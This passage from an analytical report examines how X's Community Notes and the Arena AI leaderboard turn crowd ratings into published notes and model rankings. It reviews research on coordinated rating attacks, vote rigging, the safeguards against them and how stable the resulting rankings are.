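The algorithm worked as intended. It measures whether people on both sides find a note helpful, and on this subject they did not. The ratings look the same whether one side rejects a correction because it is wrong or because that side welcomes the rumour. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can veto a basic fact-check. Removing the veto would be risky too, because it also stops partisans from attaching false corrections to their opponents' posts. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the rumour was true, and X did not display those either.

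### Notes that disappear after display

A published note can be hidden again, because people keep rating it once it is visible. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status and disappeared from the post. Notes about health or politics and notes on posts by influential users were more likely to be hidden again.

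When a note is displayed, the number of ratings jumps and the mix of raters changes. Chuai and colleagues found that raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more negative. Their counterfactual analysis suggests that the opponents' ratings accounted for a substantial part of the later disappearances of displayed notes. Some of these notes presumably deserved to be hidden, since a larger crowd can catch a mistake that the early raters missed. But if visibility itself provokes opposition, a note can disappear without anyone having found a fault in it.

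### The Oversight Board's opinion on Meta

Meta planned to extend its version of Community Notes beyond the United States and asked its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions, which countries to leave out. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, repeats Meta's figure that about 6% of its notes are published. Given the delays and the small number of published notes, the Board had "serious doubts" that the programme could meaningfully address harmful misinformation. It cited an analysis of the 2024 riots in Southport, England, which found that five accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts on X at the height of the unrest, and that one of those posts received a note.

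The Board also described how bridging can promote bad notes. The algorithm represents disagreement on a single scale, but in some countries people divide by religion, language, caste and party at once. Two groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority. A hostile note about that minority could then win support from both groups, and the algorithm would count this as agreement across a divide. The experts the Board consulted saw no technical reason the model couldn't use several scales.

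The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also advised leaving out countries with a history of large coordinated disinformation networks until Meta could show that its safeguards worked. The Board based this advice mostly on research about X, because Meta had given it only limited data from its own programme. Meta committed in its response, *Community Notes PAO* (2026, updated in June), to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed as the expansion develops.

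### How the crowd rates AI-written notes

Since July 2025, X has also let developers connect AI systems that write notes. X labels the notes as AI-written, and human contributors rate them like any other note. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which presents the interface for these systems, stresses that human raters still determine which notes appear.

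*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were successful. On politics, X displayed 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human ones.

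The comparison somewhat favors the AI systems. They can only write notes explaining why a post is misleading, while humans can also write notes arguing that a post is fine. Those make up about 18% of human notes, and X does not intend to display them. Leaving them out would raise the human rate to about 11%, which would only narrow the gap. The AI systems also choose different posts. For example, human volunteers write many notes about cryptocurrency scams, which the AI systems mostly ignore.

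Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, dealt with this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer, which published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared these with 1,332 human notes using 108,169 ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher than the human notes on a scale of 0 to 100, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

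Yet X displayed 13% of these AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers can add a note only after enough users have flagged a post, so they usually start late. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical AI note collected 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and the penalty on i_n has a larger effect on notes with fewer ratings. Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, although the difference in how many would have been published was not statistically significant. The lower display rate therefore seems to reflect timing more than quality.

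In R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, raters called the note unnecessary in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. Some AI notes accurately fact-checked a joke. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their own system, which sometimes took satire literally.

AI writers add notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report by the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis that eight AI bots were writing half of all Community Notes. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that lacked only ratings and estimated that about 6,200 of them would have succeeded. That estimate assumes the unrated notes are as good as the rated ones, so it may be too high if raters tend to skip weak notes. R Street recommends sending raters first to notes by authors with a good record. This would use raters' time better, but new authors would wait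 longer for a verdict.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule that would let X publish more notes without finding more raters. X would publish a note if its ratings are stronger than those of notes X has already published. The rule keeps the Core model's estimates of each rater's leniency and viewpoint but ignores i_n and f_n, so the nine ratings of zero no longer count.

It starts from the difference between each rating and that rater's usual rating. A positive difference counts as support and a negative one as opposition. The rule caps both, at the level that 90% of such differences in earlier data did not exceed, so that no single account carries too much weight. This is a per-rater cap, which the rule adds to the requirement of support from both sides. It then summarises a note in eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale:

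- the total support
- the total opposition
- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people far from the centre

One note dominates another if it has at least as much support, at least as many ratings and at least as many ratings from far-out raters on each side, and no more opposition on either. X would publish a note if it met four conditions:

1. It dominates at least five notes that X published earlier.
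2. No note that X earlier classed as "not helpful" dominates it.
3. Its total support is at least 3.0, or roughly eight typical favourable ratings.
4. It would still meet the other conditions if one more person on either side opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

The comparison uses only the ratings, so a note about vaccines can qualify by dominating five notes about football. If the rater estimates and the list of precedents are held fixed, a favourable rating can never disqualify a note, whereas under Core it can.

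Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using older notes as precedents. X had published 91,670 of them. The rule selected 105,019, made up of 69,074 that X had published and 35,945 that it had not. For the notes that both chose, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X. If X kept its current system and added the rule's choices, it would publish 39% more notes.

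To judge the quality of the added notes, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, which he had kept out of the rule's calculations. These raters marked 85.8% of the added notes as helpful, counting only "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings. The figure was 86.5% for notes that only X published and 92.0% for notes that both systems chose. The added notes were therefore about as good as those that only X published, but below X's overall average of 90.8%. X later classed only 31 of the added notes as "not helpful".

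About a third of the added notes that the rule admitted before their status locked would have failed it by the end of the two weeks. If X waited until then to decide, the rule would add 22,351 notes, which scored 91.0%, level with X's own. But waiting two weeks gives up the speed that makes a note useful. X could instead publish early and keep checking, as it does now, but then more notes would appear and later vanish.

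Lowering Core's threshold or penalty to admit a similar number of notes gave worse results than the precedent rule. But when the Gaussian scorer was loosened, the notes that only it added scored about two points higher than those that only the precedent rule added. X might therefore recover many hidden notes by adjusting a model it already runs. The test used past ratings, so it could not show how people would have reacted to the extra notes once they were visible. Chuai and colleagues' results suggest that many of these notes would have met new opposition.

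The rule would also make it harder for a few dishonest raters to hide notes but easier for them to promote notes. Under Laprevotte's proposal, X would show a note if either Core or the new rule accepted it, so raters would have to defeat both to hide a note but satisfy only the easier one to promote it. In his simulations, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the sampled notes under Core alone but only 5.6% with the rule added. Five established accounts working together could get 4.0% of the sampled pending notes published under Core alone and 17.7% with the rule. The two systems perform almost equally badly against twenty accounts, which could suppress about 92% of the notes they tried to hide and promote more than 65% of those they tried to get published.

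Laprevotte also tried a stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after losing any one favourable rating. Five accounts could then promote 11.9% of the pending notes, and one account could suppress 8.3% of the published ones. But the number of added notes fell from 35,945 to 19,927, and the median time saved fell from nearly an hour to about ten minutes.

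## Community Notes: coordinated rating and the safeguards against it

Hiding a published note takes far fewer accounts than getting a pending one published. The table gives fuller results from Laprevotte's simulated attacks on Core, which used accounts with an established rating history.

| Accounts working together | Published notes they could hide | Pending notes they could get published |
|---|---|---|
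| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

One reason is that most published notes score only slightly above the 0.40 required for publication. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of Core, the median published note scores 0.416.

The other reason is that bridging lets either side block a note. In the earlier example with half the raters at each end of the viewpoint scale, a note that both sides rate 1 scores 0.5. If just over a fifth of the raters on one side, about a tenth of all raters, switch to 0, the score falls below 0.40.

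### A simulation of bad raters

Truong and colleagues tested how large a hostile minority the algorithm can withstand. They ran X's open-source code on about 1.84 million artificial ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, with the number of ratings per note and per rater copied from X's real data. Each rating depended on the note's true helpfulness, the rater's leniency and how well their viewpoints matched, plus random noise. The algorithm makes these same assumptions, so the test favored it. Even with no bad raters, the algorithm hid 30% to 40% of the good notes. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it hid only 1.3%.

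Truong and colleagues then made some raters dishonest. These raters reversed their ratings on notes that deserved publication and rated other notes normally. When they targeted every good note, about 12% of raters were enough to keep all the good notes hidden. When they targeted only good notes from one side of the viewpoint scale, it took about 20% of raters. The share of that side's notes that the algorithm published then fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the other side's notes were unaffected.

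The 20% figure applies when honest raters are not polarised and rate notes from both sides equally often. Truong and colleagues also tested polarised raters, and raters who mostly chose notes from their own side or mostly from the other side. Depending on the combination, 5% to 19% of raters could hide 90% of the good notes they targeted.

X tries to catch bad raters with a filter that discards a rater's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match the algorithm's verdicts. This caps the influence of anyone who persistently disagrees with the outcome. In the simulation, the filter removed nearly all the indiscriminate bad raters until they reached about 12% of the total. Beyond that point, they had shifted the verdicts enough that their ratings matched. When the bad raters were coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest. Turning the filter off changed the results very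 little, so in these tests it discarded honest ratings while providing almost no protection.

A fifth of X's raters would be more than 200,000 people, and nobody has documented a campaign of that size. But the simulation spread its bad raters across all the notes, and a small group could concentrate on a few. The average note had 92 ratings, so the group would need to supply only about 18 to make up a fifth. In other respects the simulation was harsher than reality. Its bad raters recognised good notes without error, and its test for publication applied the basic limits on i_n and f_n but left out most of X's other safeguards.

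### Accounts that feign disagreement

The algorithm infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so one person can run several accounts that appear to hold opposing views and then have them agree about a note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus in *Gaming Consensus* (ICML 2026). In their simulation, 100 such accounts had viewpoint scores from −0.4 to 0.4, while real raters' scores range from about −1 to 1.

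They then took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each one over the threshold of 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes scoring below | Using positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Using positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (low enough for a "not helpful" verdict) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
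| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median could cross the threshold this way, assumes accounts across the full range of viewpoints. For the range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. Some of the notes below the median are also likely to be good.

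The calculation assumes that nobody else rates the note in the meantime. On X, people who rate a note after it is displayed may lower its score enough to hide it again. On the other hand, Selvam and colleagues added ratings one at a time, choosing the most effective each time, and a search over whole combinations might find that fewer ratings are enough. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, just as a favourable one can lower it.

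They estimate that promoting one note would cost $30.50. Ten accounts each need a phone number, at $3 for a month's prepaid plan, and casting ten ratings by hand takes about 50 cents' worth of labour at California's minimum wage. The estimate leaves out the work of building the accounts' rating histories. At the same wage, the histories in the simulation would add nearly $50 for ten accounts. The estimate also counts only one month of phone service, although X requires accounts to be at least six months old. But an attacker could reuse the accounts, and the phone plans and ratings would cost about $2 a note if they promoted twenty notes in a month.

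Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern on the team. This let them deploy a defence on X before they published the attack, but it also gives them an interest in how secure the programme looks. They tested only the core model, so the 10.7% and $30.50 figures don't account for the safeguards X adds to it. Other platforms that adopt the core model would have to add their own safeguards.

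### Documented campaigns

The campaigns that journalists have found tried to hide notes. The news site Indicator identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British general election to protect posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others linked to the Conservative Party. The accounts regularly added notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

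The matching texts and votes are strong evidence of coordination, but its effect is less certain. Indicator inferred the effect from an unusually high loss of visible notes on 84 posts. Five accounts could plausibly have caused this loss, since five established accounts could hide two-thirds of published notes in Laprevotte's simulation. But Chuai and colleagues found that political notes disappear more often anyway. Some of the group's objections to notes were also correct, and it is unclear who ran the accounts.

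*Get Noted* (2025), in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), describes a second case, in which a Telegram channel publicly recruited a brigade. In March 2025 the channel, Shadow of Ezra, asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as not helpful. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine, and the note refuted it. X had given the note helpful status about three hours after it was proposed, but the note lost it about a day later. CJR's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

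The appeals are on record, but the only evidence that they worked is the timing. Many displayed notes lose their status without such appeals, and how many subscribers were eligible to rate notes, or did so, is unknown. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* quotes a different allegation from Musk, X's owner, that the programme is "gamed by governments & legacy media". Neither of these cases supports his claim, because the Telegram channels were defending their own posts and nobody has identified the organiser of the British accounts.

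### What the safeguards limit and what they cost

X first limits who can rate. An account must be at least six months old and have a phone number from a trusted carrier, which makes it harder for one person to control many accounts. Stricter checks would make this harder still, but they would exclude some honest volunteers. Requiring real-world ID would also conflict with the programme's promise of anonymity, which protects contributors from retaliation.

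Once accounts start rating notes, X looks for groups whose ratings are suspiciously alike. It may drop their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them to see how much it changes. This caps the group's influence and makes reusing accounts risky, because the pattern becomes clearer with every note they all rate.

These safeguards can discount honest raters who happen to resemble one another. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that raters repeatedly rate notes on the same people's posts. They estimate that a very active rater eventually rates notes on posts by about 430 different authors, compared with 970 if the ratings were spread at random. Two strangers who follow the same politicians and share opinions will therefore rate many of the same notes alike. X loses two honest opinions if it mistakes them for a coordinated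 group.

Another check limits the influence of the most active raters. X recalculates each note's score without the top 0.1%, about 1,300 of the 1.3 million people who have rated notes. If the new score is too low, the note needs more ratings.

Nudo and colleagues' results show why X might want this check. A fifth of raters supply about 80% of all ratings, and in a sample of notes on posts by Republican and Democratic accounts, the most active tenth of raters were more polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran X's code without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their helpful status.

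The same experiment gives an idea of the downside. Some of the 4,587 notes were presumably good, and some of them may have failed only because they had fewer ratings left to outweigh the penalty on i_n. X's check is meant only to delay a note, but the delay may often become permanent, as with that penalty. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can rate or giving very active raters less weight. Either would cap each rater's influence across the whole site, restricting the most dedicated volunteers along with the most partisan.

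X also requires a note to have at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each half of the viewpoint scale. A one-sided group can't meet this requirement alone, but accounts that feign opposing views meet it easily, and Selvam and colleagues expect it to add only a few ratings to the number an attack needs. The requirement is a greater burden on honest notes where one side has few raters, since those notes have to wait for four "helpful" ratings from that side.

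### Why a 1% sample takes 100 times as many accounts

Selvam and colleagues added a defence that stops attackers from choosing which notes to rate. X asks a random sample of contributors to rate a note and calculates a second score from their ratings alone. If the score from all ratings differs too much from the sample's score, X does not display the note. This resembles a total cap, with the sample in place of the expert.

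Suppose an attacker needs ten ratings to promote a note. If anyone may rate it, ten accounts are enough. If only a random 1% of accounts may rate it, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts to expect ten in the sample, which raises the cost of a month of phone plans from $30 to $3,000. With a 10% sample, the attacker would need 100 accounts.

An attacker with a thousand accounts would still get fewer than ten into the sample almost half the time, because the number selected varies from note to note. For a 95% chance of getting at least ten, the attacker needs about 1,570 accounts.

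The hundredfold increase comes from the cost model, not from measurements on X. It assumes that an attacker needs as many ratings in the sample as they would need without sampling. But a sample also contains fewer honest ratings to outweigh, so the real increase could be smaller. Sampling also doesn't lower the proportion of fake accounts. If a fifth of all eligible accounts were fake, about a fifth of the sample would be too, so an attacker who could afford enough fake accounts could still succeed.

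A smaller sample gives more protection but includes fewer honest people. If X picked out 1% of the ratings that notes already receive, a note with 50 ratings would have half a sampled rating on average. X therefore has to ask people to rate notes they would not otherwise have rated, and so far it has few such ratings. Laprevotte compared two groups of more than 11,000 notes. Each group contained the notes that would have been published under a different alternative rule. Only 5.5% of the notes in one group and 28.8% in the other had at least three ratings from the sample. Displaying notes without enough sampled ratings leaves them unprotected by the check, but waiting for more ratings delays good notes.

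Most of these safeguards, including the minimum support, the recalculation without the busiest raters and the check against the sample, make it harder to publish a bad note but can't restore a good note that a brigade has voted down. X also raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 for notes that many raters mark with certain complaints, such as unreliable sources. Selvam and colleagues point out that hostile raters could exploit this rule to hide a note using fewer votes.

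Detecting coordinated raters helps against suppression because X can drop their votes. X also lets some notes keep their helpful status until their scores fall to 0.39, but that margin is small. The random sample could also protect good notes if X displayed those that sampled raters rated highly, but that rule would need many more sampled ratings than X has.

### Open data and security

X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, its rating data. Anyone can use these to reconstruct the model and estimate how a new rating would affect a note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that the computing costs at most about $20, and they see no way to raise that cost meaningfully without making the system less open. The delay gives some protection because attackers can't watch ratings arrive on a new note. X's terms forbid using the data for manipulation, but they don't deter people who are willing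 to break them.

The same openness let Selvam and colleagues find the weakness and let outside researchers measure the effects of bad raters and very active ones. It also lets journalists look for groups of accounts that vote together.

Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains that its algorithm, adapted from X's, combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus into one score. According to Truong and colleagues, neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or algorithm. Attackers therefore know roughly how Meta's system works but can't easily calculate the effect of their ratings. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has manipulated the system or how many good notes its safeguards hide. Secrecy would not remove the attacker's largest expense, which is the accounts.

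### Safety and speed

X could make attacks harder by raising the threshold or requiring more ratings, but fewer good notes would then appear, and they would appear later. Even now, X waits another 30 to 60 minutes before displaying a note that has passed every check. Tests that block automated rating would also slow honest volunteers, and they would add little work to an attack in which ten ratings take under two minutes.

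Slow notes are a particular problem in emergencies. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes a case study of false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% of the widely shared claims in its sample received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

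## Arena: public votes that rank AI models

Arena ranks AI models by public vote. Unlike Community Notes, it doesn't require agreement between people who usually disagree, so a one-sided crowd can raise a model's score by casting enough votes. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders first called it Chatbot Arena and later LMArena.

A visitor types a prompt, and two models picked at random answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote.

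By mid-2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months*, by its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*. Arena earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so some of its customers are in the industry whose models it ranks.

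### From votes to scores

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per competitor. (Developers also use it to train reward models.) If models A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 50 points gives the stronger model a 57% chance, 100 points gives it 64%, and 400 points gives it 91%. Arena chooses the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

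Suppose no voter has compared models A and C, but A has won 60 of its 100 battles with B, and C has won 61 of its 100 battles with B. A's lead over B is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70.4 points, and C's is about 77.7. C therefore ranks first, about 7 points ahead of A.

The formula limits the effect of a single vote. Each vote pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a force equal to 1 minus the predicted chance of that outcome. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a vote for it has a force of 0.1 and a vote for its opponent has a force of 0.9. The force never exceeds 1, but the formula doesn't limit how many votes one person casts, so Arena has to set that limit elsewhere.

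### The policy in force

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to models that are available to the public or will be within two weeks. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena lists it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will keep testing it until it has published the score.

Developers can also test unreleased models, including several variants of one model, under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. If they later release a model tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least a fifth of battles must be between two public models. Arena shows some models more often than others, so it reweights the votes to keep unequal exposure from biasing the scores.

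The 1,000-vote minimum affects how easily a few people can move a new model's score. A model with 1,000 votes that wins half its battles against equally strong opponents needs about 61 extra wins to raise its score by 20 points. With 50,000 votes, it would need about 3,050. A higher minimum would make new models' scores harder to manipulate, but those models would wait longer to appear on the leaderboard.

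### Simulations of vote rigging

Hidden names also make rigging harder, because voters must recognise a model to favour it deliberately. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this protection is weak. In tests with 22 models, they recognised a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated dishonest voting on an offline copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes.

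| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First to fifth | 1,315 | 82,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows. The attackers needed about 66 interactions for each vote because the site chose which two of the 129 models appeared in each battle, and the one they wanted to promote rarely came up. Random pairing therefore makes an attack harder, in much the same way as X's random sampling of raters. The model in 129th place was easier to promote than the one in fifth partly because it had only 2,443 votes, compared with 47,703.

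*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can also raise their model's rank by voting in battles where it doesn't appear. In the three-model example, C leads A by 7 points, and both have met only B. If B gets two more votes against C, C has 61 wins in 102 battles, and its lead over B falls to 69 points. A is still 70 points ahead of B, so it moves into first place without taking part in either battle.

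In the simulations, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about ten places on average when the attacker used every battle, and by about four when the attacker used only battles that included the model. Using every battle still raised the favoured model five or six places when the site never showed it. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the gain by only about one place. Most models in these tests were in the middle or lower part of the table, so the results are less informative about attempts to reach first place.

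Both teams warned the platform in 2024, before publishing. Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper includes a note that Chatbot Arena was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". However, an anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged votes with a script and profited by betting on the rankings. The platform replied that it had protections against such scripts, but there is no public evidence of whether the votes counted.

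### What limits on voters cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of recognising the model

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number each account may take. The brackets mean that the number of accounts is rounded up to a whole number. Without limits, one free account is enough, and almost the entire cost is the roughly $440 the team spent on recognising the model.

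A limit of 100 actions per account turns the 206,000 interactions needed to lift the fifth-placed model into 2,060 accounts.

| Actions allowed per account | Accounts needed for 206,000 interactions |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1 |
| 1,000 | 206 |
| 100 | 2,060 |
| 20 | 10,300 |

A login requirement and a rate limit together form a per-rater cap, and neither is much use alone. If each account needed its own phone plan at $3 a month, the price used in the Community Notes estimate, 2,060 accounts would cost $6,180. Accounts that need only an email address would be much cheaper. An attacker who takes longer also needs fewer accounts. If the limit is 100 actions a day, 69 accounts can finish in a month.

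The platform had rate limits, bot protection and some detection of malicious users before the study, and it was adding login and further bot checks when the paper appeared. Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can't stop an attacker who hires enough real people. Fans of a company could also organize an attack without pay, since 2,060 of them could each use the site 100 times without exceeding the limit.

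An attacker would have to bear any added cost per action 206,000 times. Rejecting or discounting previously used prompts is one way to add such a cost. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing a new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20, which comes to $453,200 for the whole attack. That may be too high, since Min and colleagues could also recognise models from their answers to prompts the researchers had not prepared for.

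### What the limits cost honest voters

Most people already have an email address or a phone number, so logging in takes little effort. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues expect some people to use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. A person might not ask about an illness or a legal problem while logged in, and the leaderboard would then reflect fewer of the questions people really have.

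A rate limit discards votes from the most active visitors. The paper mentions the option of setting the limit at the median number of queries per honest user, which half of honest users would reach or exceed. Discounting repeated prompts would also reduce the weight of careful comparisons, such as most of the votes from someone who puts the same difficult question to thirty pairs of models.

Anomaly detection looks for people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. Huang, Nasr and colleagues flag a voter if a typical person would produce votes that unusual less than 1% of the time. The test would therefore wrongly flag about one in a hundred typical voters, and a larger share of honest voters with unusual preferences.

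Some of these people may simply speak another language. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages and found that voters agreed much more within a language than across all languages. Grok-4 was among the top five of 52 models overall but came last with voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. A test that compares voters with the average could therefore wrongly flag an honest Arabic speaker as someone running a campaign against Grok.

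Detection also fails against attackers who imitate the average voter, which they can do by following the public ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose adding random errors to the published scores. An attacker who votes according to the altered ranking reproduces its errors and can be detected by them. In their simulation, larger errors exposed more attackers but moved models further from their true ranks on the public leaderboard.

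Blurred scores would also conflict with Arena's openness. The company publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, and its research page lists an April 2026 release of the complete history of its leaderboards. Outsiders, including attackers, could use the published votes to remove some of the blur.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards surprising votes instead of suspicious voters. If the scores gave one model more than a 70% chance of winning and it lost, the filter ignored the vote. This reduced the attackers' gain from about ten places to six or seven. But when a model has a 71% chance, 29% of honest votes should go to its opponent, and the filter removes all of them, so the favourite appears to win every time. If the favourite's original score was too high, the filter also discards the votes that would correct it.

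Outsiders can't check how well a per-voter cap would work on Arena. Moondra and colleagues note that the public dataset they used doesn't identify voters and that one person may have cast several of the votes. Outsiders therefore can't use it to recalculate the ranking without the busiest voters, as Nudo and colleagues did for Community Notes. Arena could add an anonymous number for each voter, but this would link all of a person's prompts, which together might reveal who they are.

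### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes could decide first place even if every voter were honest and voted only once. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader.

Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation. For two models with similar scores, they estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between them. They removed the votes with the largest effect, then recalculated all the scores exactly to see whether the order had changed. This recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

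| Data | Comparisons removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, public voters | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert annotators | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

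The two Arena votes decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In both, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Removing these votes had the largest effect because surprising results influence the scores most. The second-placed version had taken part in more battles than any other model, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain the result.

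Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was more stable because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. Expert annotators can widen the gap between models. If experts prefer one model 60% of the time, but half the voters choose at random and the rest vote like experts, the model wins only 55% of the votes.

But the gap between the scores also matters. If one model beats another by 501 votes to 499, removing three of the winner's votes reverses the order. If it wins by 550 to 450, it takes 101. The voters could be equally skilled in both cases. Even in the basketball data, which come from game results rather than opinions, removing 17 of the 109,892 games changes which team comes first.

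MT-bench compares only six models, while the Arena data covers 64, so neighbouring models on Arena probably have closer scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues confirmed that rankings are more sensitive where scores are closer. MT-bench's ranking was also fairly stable when AI systems judged the answers, which suggests that human expertise isn't the whole explanation.

Near-ties remain common. Moondra and colleagues report that on 4 May 2026 only 50 points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth. By the formula above, the leader would win 57% of its battles against the fiftieth model (their paper gives 53%). Nearly two-thirds of the votes they analysed that had a clear winner cancelled out, because another voter had chosen the other model in the same pair. Their results by language show that some of this cancellation comes from groups with different preferences, though equally good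 models would also produce it.

Stricter limits on voters wouldn't separate models that are nearly equal. Arena can show readers that the order is uncertain. Since November 2025, it has published a "rank spread" beside each score, which gives the best and worst positions the model could plausibly hold.

### Adding, reversing and removing votes

Removing votes tests how stable a ranking is, but an outside attacker can't delete other people's votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also tested adding and reversing votes. On the same 57,477 Arena votes, they could change the leader by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. On MT-bench, changing the leader took 92 removals or 46 reversals, and adding votes equal to 5% of the data did not change it.

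Huang, Shen and colleagues had needed to remove only two votes from the Arena data. Both methods find a number of votes that is enough but may not be the smallest, so their results can differ widely. On WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by AI, the newer method removed 179 votes and the older one 18.

Nine added votes is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the rigging simulations. But the nine-vote result comes from a much smaller data set, with about 57,000 votes instead of 1.7 million, and its top two models were almost tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could also choose the most effective pairs of models, whereas a visitor to Arena has to vote on the pair shown.

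Changing which model ranks first doesn't require dishonest votes. Nine votes were still enough when each went to the model with the higher score, which is the expected outcome. Whoever chooses which models to compare can therefore change first place without influencing any voter. On Arena, the company makes that choice, and a cap on voters doesn't limit the company's choice.

Showing uncertainty helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test, this time requiring two neighbouring models to swap places and end up with uncertainty ranges that no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their data sets. For 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, it took 19 removals instead of two, or 12 reversals instead of one.

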